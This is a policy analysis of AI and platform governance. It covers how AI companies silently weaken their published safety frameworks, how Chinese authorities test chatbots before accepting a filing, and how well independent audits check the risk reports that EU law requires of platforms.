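SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. If a company promises to test its models every six months and later deletes the promise, an official who reads only the current text won't know the company ever made it.

Two of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study. Some commitments became weaker or less specific without a clear explanation. A company can have good reasons for such changes, such as learning that a commitment was badly designed, and its practice may even have improved. Outsiders can't tell whether either is true unless the company explains the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often companies explain their revisions.

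### Counting silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks, 43 texts in all, and whatever the companies had published about their revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document.

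A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what the company will disclose, or what happens after a given result. For example, replacing "we will test" with "we may test" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction. Otherwise it is silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

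strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft made 21 material changes to its safety framework in February 2026. It announced 3 of them, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 62% (13 of 21) on the lenient count and 86% (18 of 21) on the strict count, which includes the partly announced changes.

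Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes a change log with six items, one of which is "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, but it now promises to do so at least every twelve. Zhu counts this change as partly announced, because "adjusting" could mean more often or less often.

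Another item covers the "cadence" of Microsoft's in-depth tests for dangerous capabilities. The company used to promise to repeat these tests at least every six months. It now promises to repeat them if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, and keeps a six-monthly deadline only for a lighter screening test.

The log covers other changes only with a catch-all item about edits "for clarity and transparency". For example, Microsoft wrote in 2025 that test results and outside risk factors "then inform" its decision on how dangerous a model is, but in 2026 it wrote that they "may also inform" it. The log also omits an improvement, a new promise to disclose, where applicable, how far outside experts took part in the testing. Microsoft would have had no reason to leave that out if it wanted to hide its weaker commitments.

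### What the companies left out

The table gives Zhu's results for the eight revisions where the company gave some account of the changes. The last two columns use the strict standard, and "weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, not fully announced | Strengthened, not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
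| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
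| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| *All eight* | 392 | 64% | 30% | 130 of 187 | 28 of 54 |

Overall, the companies did not announce 30% of material changes and only partly announced another 34%. Zhu left the other four revisions out of these rates because they were all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Leaving them out makes the industry look more transparent. If we count xAI's 88 material changes as unannounced, the unannounced share rises to 43%, and the share that was either unannounced or only partly announced rises to 71%.

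Some companies change their frameworks without changing the version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text, also labelled 1.1. The first text covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched them.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the companies' changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. About a quarter of these changes strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, which Zhu counts as weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is still 70%. The companies also added 173 new commitments. When these are included, the share falls to 48% of all material changes.

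Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings. This is the most troubling of Zhu's results for a regulator, because it suggests that a company's account makes a revision look safer than it is. It is also the least robust, partly because Google DeepMind didn't fully announce any of its 23 weakenings. Without its two revisions, the gap shrinks to 65% against 59%. On the lenient standard, companies failed to announce 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. So companies mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but are less likely to make the direction clear.

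### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The company reworded it in September 2025:

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
| Effect on AI progress | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

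Suppose one of Google DeepMind's models has sped up AI progress to 2.5 times its 2020–2024 pace. Under the old wording, an official could point out that this exceeds the company's own example of a substantial acceleration. The new wording gives no number for comparison and doesn't say which years count as "historical". The company also dropped the word "can", so a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so no longer seems to meet the threshold.

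Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that they had "sharpened" the definitions of their capability thresholds. A reader would learn that the definitions had changed but would probably expect the new ones to be more exact. Zhu counts this change as partly announced.

The loss of "can" and of the fixed baseline would be material, but Google DeepMind could fairly argue that the loss of "e.g. 2x" is not, because it was only an example and Zhu's rules treat the loss of an example as immaterial.

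### Longer explanations are not more complete

In an account of more than 14,000 words of its February 2026 revision, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. Zhu nevertheless found 27 unannounced changes. For example, Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moved its commitments on security audits to another document.

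Google DeepMind's April 2026 account was a list of changes at the back of the framework. It was only 358 words but had the lowest strict rate of the eight accounts. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update was the company's only one without a press release.

Across the eight revisions, the rate tended to fall as the number of separate items in the account rose, and was less closely related to the number of words. Eight revisions are too few to establish either pattern. OpenAI's 2025 changelog had twelve items but omitted an important change. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing, but replaced that promise with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion.

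A marked-up version, or redline, is the most complete kind of account because it shows every word the company added or deleted. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the large one in February 2026. Zhu traced one of the five in full and found 61 commitments and 5 material changes. The redline showed all 5, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted one and didn't say whether another strengthened or weakened the framework. Even with the redline, a reader has to separate the material changes from corrected dates and other small edits, then work out the direction of each change.

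A company can make a change to its safety framework clear in a single line. Meta wrote in its 2026 change log that the measure for high-risk models "changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Readers can see both the old rule and the new one, and that the new one is weaker.

### How far to trust the figures

No other person checked Zhu's coding. Zhu wrote the coding rules, used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the first round, and settled the disputed cases alone. The later checks also relied on versions of Claude. Models from the same family may misread text in the same ways, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study.

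The models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The lenient rate also depends heavily on how generously one reads vague sentences. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is steadier but harsher, since it counts a vague mention as no mention.

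The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%. We have no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so we can't say whether 64% is unusually high.

Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write a changelog may describe the revision as they planned it, theme by theme, and overlook individual sentences that changed. That would explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they report weakenings less completely than strengthenings. Organisations may also prefer to talk about what they have added. Zhu has published the coding with supporting quotations and promises to correct any entry that a developer shows to be wrong.

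Weakening a safety framework can also be the right decision. The research organisation GovAI argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "early and evolving research", and the company expects to change it substantially. Regulators shouldn't treat every weakened commitment as a failure, but they need to know about the change before they can ask whether the reasons for it are good.

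### Explaining a change and listing it

California and the EU both require companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires companies to publish a justification for any "material modification" but doesn't define that term. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a changelog "describing how and why" the company updated its framework, with a version number and date.

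Neither rule clearly requires the company to list each commitment it has changed. Microsoft's line about adjusting its update cadence arguably satisfies both, because it describes how the framework changed (Microsoft adjusted the cadence) and why (to align with regulation). But it doesn't disclose that reviews may now happen half as often.

The strict rate did not fall after SB 53 took effect. Zhu found 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, and the law does not cover all of the later documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is voluntary, though leaving it out still gives 67%.

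Anthropic's SB 53 framework also has a changelog. In the March 2026 entry, the company says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This gives a reason for the change, but readers can't tell from it whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers couldn't compare them to find out.

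xAI's latest revision is a more obvious matter for California's Attorney General. In June 2026 the company replaced a numerical limit on how often its model may be dishonest in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. This was one of 44 material changes in that revision, and Zhu found no published explanation for any of them. Whether xAI broke the law depends on whether it counts as a large developer, whether it published a justification somewhere Zhu didn't find, and whether changes like these amount to a "material modification".

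Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry might then read: "Framework review: from every six months to at least every twelve months. Weaker." Meta's 2026 revision would need 81 entries, but these would fill only a few pages, and the company already knows what it changed.

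The EU's AI Office needs such a list less than California does. It receives each update in full within five business days and can compare the versions itself, although it would still have to pick out the material changes. California's officials depend on what companies publish, and SB 53's publication rules don't require a company to keep old versions online.

A list would also give officials something to enforce. Currently, a company can leave a weakened commitment out of its explanation without clearly breaking any rule. If it had to publish a complete list, omitting an entry would itself be a breach. The omission might also count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 already prohibits.

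Companies would still have to decide which changes are material. They would sometimes disagree with officials about whether a change makes a commitment stricter or looser, especially when it does both in different respects. Zhu also warns that a company could technically comply by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the ones that matter.

Requiring companies to list changes to their frameworks would not help with commitments that are already vague. Google DeepMind's threshold now uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. The company could decide next year that the word means three times the historical rate rather than twice, and it would have no change to list because the text would be the same.

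## How Chinese authorities test models before accepting a filing

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to meet pass marks set by a national standard, whereas SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and word them loosely. Chinese officials also test the model themselves before they accept the filing. Chinese lawyers call this procedure the large-model filing. It is required in addition to the ordinary algorithm filing, which officials seem to check mainly for completeness.

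### Documents, test accounts and repeated rounds

Chinese law specifies little about the testing procedure. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and otherwise refer companies to the 2022 filing rules. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, worked out what happens in practice from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. One of the lawyers explained that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might come later. In 2026 Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for combining online filing with offline testing.

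A company usually completes the ordinary filing first. If the product is open to the public, the company then submits further documents, including:

- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement
- the rules given to the people who label its training data
- the list of keywords the service blocks
- the questions the company used to test the model

The company also creates test accounts so that the provincial internet authorities can put questions to the model before release. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, until the CAC is satisfied. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing, but did not say to whom. Others thought provincial offices merely forwarded the documents to Beijing. Practice may have differed between provinces.

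### The national standard

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the self-assessment method in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the same pass marks. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large models. Some of the companies that have to pass the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped write the standard.

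The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as harming their health, reputation or privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

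The company writes at least 2,000 test questions. At least 50 must cover each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover.

It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

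| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
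| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filter removes or changes it, so users should see fewer bad answers than the mark allows.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Human reviewers judge 925 of 1,000 answers acceptable and the software passes 931, both above the minimum of 900. The chatbot refuses 286 of the 300 questions it should refuse, one more than the required 285. But it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, above the limit of 15. The chatbot fails because the standard requires it to meet every threshold.

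The company now has to get the chatbot to answer at least three more harmless questions. Training it to refuse less often may also make it answer some questions it should refuse, and the chatbot can make only one more such mistake and still pass. This trade-off may be one reason some companies need several rounds.

### What officials can check

If a company reports that 97% of its chatbot's answers were acceptable, officials can repeat the test, because they have the questions and an account for using the chatbot. Two fair 1,000-question tests of the same model would rarely differ by more than about two percentage points. If officials get 91%, the company's figure is wrong, the model has changed, or the two sides graded the answers differently.

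Graders could judge the same answer differently. People can disagree about what harms the national image, and the standard leaves each company to write its own rules for recognising the 31 risks.

The company also writes the questions, so it could choose easy ones. Officials can guard against this by reading the questions and asking their own through the test accounts.

A more serious weakness is that the 90% mark covers all the risks together. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 questions concern danger to someone's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of them. The chatbot could give a harmful answer to all 10 and still score 99% if its other answers were acceptable. Officials would learn more from a separate score for each risk.

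Under TC260's 2024 document, a company also had to state whether it met each requirement and supply evidence. If it missed one, it could explain how it planned to meet it. If the company carried out the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review had to sign the report, which made it harder to blame a junior employee for a false one. The 2025 standard leaves out these reporting rules, although the CAC may still apply them through its filing instructions.

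### Registration or licence

Two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, describe the filing system in nearly opposite ways. Angela Zhang cites lawyers who said that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license". Matt Sheehan writes that regulators treated registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Officials would mainly learn which models exist under the system Zhang describes, but under the one Sheehan describes they could also keep a model off the market.

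The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots, since officials got access before release and could delay it. But the Bit Wise interviews took place between April and June 2024, when the procedure was new and still changing. Pi and colleagues describe similar consultations and repeated testing in 2026, which suggests that these practices were not just early improvisation.

Zhang's description now fits products built on someone else's model. According to the CAC's November 2026 notice, an app that directly calls a model already on file only has to register with the local internet authority. Pi and colleagues describe registration as record-keeping that requires no prior substantive approval. In practice, China licenses public models and registers many of the products that use them.

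The authorities are also accepting models faster. They had accepted 190 by August 2024, according to Bit Wise, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). They accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, which brought the total to 1,245. They accepted 133 of these in September and October.

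It is unclear how they managed this. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs. Since then the authorities may have hired more testers, companies may have become better at preparing, or the tests may have become shallower, but the published totals don't show which of these happened.

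### What happens without a filing number

A company can wait a long time for acceptance. Apple released Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. Chinese regulators approved it only in July 2026, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reports that in November Apple also registered it for iPads and Macs. Apple was also reportedly working with the Chinese partners Baidu and Alibaba, so we can't tell how much of the 21-month delay testing caused.

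Bit Wise expected some companies to avoid the wait by concentrating on business customers or launching abroad first. If many do, officials will test fewer of Chinese companies' models, though models sold to the Chinese public will still go through the full filing.

App stores help enforce the filing rules. Pi and colleagues found that some stores have removed apps that broke the rules. Huawei's store now checks whether generative AI services have a filing. Apps already on the market must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so a store or a user can check for the number without knowing how the model works.

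In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI. Failure to file or register a model was among its first targets. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's report on the campaign's first phase (2026). Beijing's internet authority took down a batch of apps, and Guangdong's summoned companies for questioning.

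The 14,000 products are more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. But they include products with weak content filters, poisoned training data or missing labels on AI-generated content, and some may not have needed to file. The campaign shows that officials punish companies for not filing, but we can't use it to estimate how many they caught for this.

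### Rejections and untested risks

The CAC publishes the filings it accepts but not the ones it rejects. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some may remain stuck for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The other 55% is not a failure rate, because research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

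Outsiders also don't know what officials ask through the test accounts. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise said that controlling content was the priority, and the standard's questions suggest the same. Of the 1,130 questions that a company must devote to particular risks, 850 (75%) cover risks concerning socialist values and discrimination.

TC260's test requirements barely cover catastrophic risks. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy or modify itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it required no test questions on these dangers and set no pass mark for them. The 2025 standard omits this passage. Instructions for a weapon might still count as promoting terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws", and officials may ask about weapons in their own tests. But a company can meet every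 pass mark in the standard without measuring whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, covers biological weapons but has no published pass mark.

Chinese policy documents discuss these dangers more than the filing standard does. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which they describe as a roadmap for future standards. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research organisation Concordia AI, reported that a third version followed in September 2026. The newsletter also reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

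None of this has yet added a test for catastrophic risk to the filing standard. The AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law also created no new binding duties for developers, as AI Safety in China explains. Such a test would most likely come through rules for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China. A report on agents has since proposed eight new standards, including one on security testing. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

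## What independent audits add to the EU risk reports

Chinese officials question a chatbot themselves before they accept its filing, whereas in the EU the first outsider to check a platform's risk report is an auditor whom the platform chooses and pays. According to Zornetta (2026), the demand for such checks rests on the assumption that transparency reports can guide public policy only if someone can reliably verify them. The audits published so far confirm that most platforms have a procedure for assessing risks, but they provide much weaker evidence of whether the platforms judged those risks correctly or whether their safeguards work.

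### How an audit works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets the rules for these audits. The platform chooses a firm, checks that it is independent and competent, and signs an agreement that the auditor later attaches to its report. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, meaning the checks it runs on its own compliance, and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge that compliance. The auditor can then demand data, staff interviews, and access to the platform's premises and test versions of its systems.

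The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, before it concludes whether the platform has met a legal duty. If it can't reach that level, it issues a disclaimer. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform responds to the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report, which it later publishes with the audit.

The regulation requires auditors to analyse whether the platform assessed each risk appropriately and whether its safeguards are effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after the platform introduced them. Few risk reports contain such a comparison, so a thorough audit could supply the information readers most lack. But auditors have to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or judge a test necessary.

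### Judging platforms by their own benchmarks

Auditors of systemic risk have no equivalent of the detailed accounting standards available to auditors of company accounts. The regulation requires them to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform supplies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the regulation recommends no standard definitions, methods or datasets.

A common measure would be hard to devise for services as different as an encyclopaedia and a shopping site, and not every expert wanted one. Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, criticised the use of numerical scores for the probability and severity of risks. They suggested describing the risks as standard scenarios so that people could compare audits. The final rules on auditing risk assessments contain no such scenarios.

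The effect is easiest to see in a simpler duty than risk assessment, the DSA's requirement that platforms suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour regional block. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook against the wording of the law, supplemented by Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law.

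Someone who posts illegal material six times a year never triggers Facebook's rule, and an auditor who accepts the rule's definition has no grounds to object. Even an auditor who thinks a benchmark is too lenient may reach a positive conclusion. According to the regulation's introductory notes, the right conclusion is "positive with comments" when a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark.

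Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they measure compliance with the platform's reading of it. If they do, different auditors would read the same duty differently, as lower courts do, but Holznagel considers this an advantage while the law is new.

Still, the audits made these definitions public. Readers also learned that Facebook considers a response to a user's complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours. The Commission can decide whether 72 hours or seven violations is good enough, which it can't do with a promise to act promptly.

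### The first round

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits published in late 2024. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews all 19 audits' opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which cover risk assessments and safeguards. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments. Four services under investigation by the Commission (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received disclaimers, and only X received negative opinions.

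The favourable opinions mostly concern procedure. Auditors checked that a platform had a documented process, had linked its risks to safeguards, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law. Their recommendations were procedural too. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to carry out the extra assessment that the DSA requires before a risky launch. Albert points out that this spared them from deciding whether any particular feature should have had that assessment.

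EY inspected how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of its risks, but Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned the scoring criteria or made its own estimate. EY also read documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. Outsiders can't make this check, so the audit improves verification. But a system can match its description and still recommend harmful videos. EY also stated that it gave no assurance about how YouTube designed, ran or monitored its algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

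Little of the testing resembled what a sceptical user might try. EY described inspecting one submission to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content. Facebook must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that users' choice of this feed wasn't saved, but EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel's examples come mostly from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube, so other auditors may have tested more.

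### What FTI found at X

X hired FTI Consulting, a firm outside the big accounting networks. FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) provides rare evidence about what X's public disclosures leave out, because the auditors worked from the complete risk assessment that X finished in September 2023.

The complete text had some of the same gaps that readers complain about in published reports. For the sale of illegal products and services, X listed five risks and five controls, but didn't say which controls addressed which risks or estimate how much each would help. It then put the remaining risk at half the original level. FTI found no logic in the document to support the reduction, so the explanation was missing from the complete text as well as the public version.

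FTI also objected to how X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to also assess the danger of leaving the posts up. X said it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw.

The finding on safeguards is the most useful to a regulator. X told FTI that it judged its controls by how much banned content its systems missed and users reported. FTI found no other measure of effectiveness, and after several discussions concluded that X didn't seem to understand such measures or consider them relevant. X may have had figures that FTI didn't see, since some of the staff FTI needed were unavailable and X redacted part of the evidence. Meta and TikTok did have figures on their safety tools but left them out of their reports.

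FTI's audit also has weaknesses. For Articles 34 and 35, it relied on documents, written statements and interviews, so most of its evidence still came from X. Its labels are also inconsistent. FTI wrote that X was "non-compliant" with Article 34(1) because it finished its first assessment late, yet rated that duty "positive with comments", a label the regulation reserves for companies that comply. X may have been worse than other platforms, as Holznagel notes, so we can't tell how much of the difference in audit opinions is due to a stricter auditor.

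### X's answer and its new auditor

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted many small corrections. For example, it repaired the link that should have led EU authorities to the right contact form. But it refused to act on either negative finding about risk until the Commission reached a decision. X argued that the Commission was already investigating the duties involved, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with X's auditor, FTI.

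X hired BDO, another accounting firm, for its next audit. BDO's report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), contains no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including most of the duties on risk.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | X's answer | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks every year (34.1) | Positive with comments | Finished the next assessment on time | No conclusion |
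| Consider how design, moderation, advertising and data use affect them (34.2) | Negative | Refused | No conclusion |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | No conclusion, because X didn't produce them | Stored its risk assessments in a dedicated folder | Positive or positive with comments |
| Take effective measures against the risks (35.1) | Negative | Refused | No conclusion |

BDO gave X no negative conclusion on any single duty, but it called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" because it couldn't judge ten of the duties. It wrote that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". A reader who saw only the two audits' overall opinions would think nothing had changed, although the second audit gives the Commission almost no information about X's risk management.

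Albert thinks X chose BDO as its auditor because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinions, since BDO belongs to an industry group that recommends doing so. The timing is consistent with this, but X may have had other reasons. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, some EU audit rules require such changes, and AliExpress also changed its auditor.

The Commission has since agreed to a stricter arrangement with X. Under an action plan to comply with the DSA, an external auditor will assess X's changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full, according to the Commission. But the board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the audit measures insufficient.

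### Why auditors withhold opinions

Auditors argue that they can't always be confident enough to reach a conclusion when the Commission is investigating a platform, because it may hold evidence they haven't seen. EY wrote in its Facebook audit that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence", and BDO gave a similar reason in its audit of X. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

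The regulation partly supports the auditors, because it recognises that an auditor may fail to reach reasonable assurance and requires only an explanation. Holznagel objects that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. The auditor's task is to assess compliance on the evidence it can get, and EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel also treats an open investigation as a warning sign that should lead an auditor to test more.

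Holznagel has the better argument. Auditors don't withhold their opinions before the Commission opens a formal case, even though it can already hold damaging evidence by then. FTI also reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating the same duties.

Disclaimers are less of a problem for the Commission than for the public, because the Commission can itself demand documents and inspect the company. But disclaimers can last a long time. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and the part on systemic risk was still open two years later. When Albert wrote, the Commission had not said whether it accepts the practice.

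### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits from the second round. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, including TikTok in the first round, so the analysis partly describes its own line of work. The table shows the results for three risk duties and, for comparison, the more concrete duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision.

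| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider design and other factors (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people of decisions (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

There were so few audits that 5% is one service and 9% is two. Auditors failed platforms far more often on notifications than on risk. Platforms may be worse at sending notices, but notices are also easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether one went out on time and mentioned the right to appeal. Nobody has set a standard for deciding whether a safeguard is "effective". KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to their broad and subjective interpretation, and sees a need for more guidance. It also found that platforms still didn't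 link their safeguards well to measurable controls, much as the advocacy groups had complained.

The auditors' overall opinions do little to distinguish the platforms, since 19 of the 23 services received a negative one. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion.

KPMG reports a "steady improvement" from the first round to the second. Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, and the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. These shares exclude conclusions that auditors withheld. When BDO declined to judge the duties on which FTI had failed X, those negative results dropped out of the count without X having fixed anything. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

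Wikipedia's results show how much the counting method matters. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round of audits and the highest share of them in the second. But its auditor gave one verdict for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that verdict to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

We don't yet have a count of the 2026 opinions on Articles 34 and 35, because companies were still publishing their documents at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir report that in this third round, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age.

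A paid auditor can therefore contradict its client and keep the job for at least another year. Auditors also reached many negative conclusions on notifications, so payment alone can't explain why they are so gentle about systemic risk. But the Pornhub case was unusually easy to judge, because the company openly refuses to check all users' ages and the Commission had published guidelines on the subject. FTI gave officials a second opinion on a fact they already knew, but in its audit of X it told them something about the company's internal methods that they couldn't have learned from the public report.

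### Researchers' access to platform data

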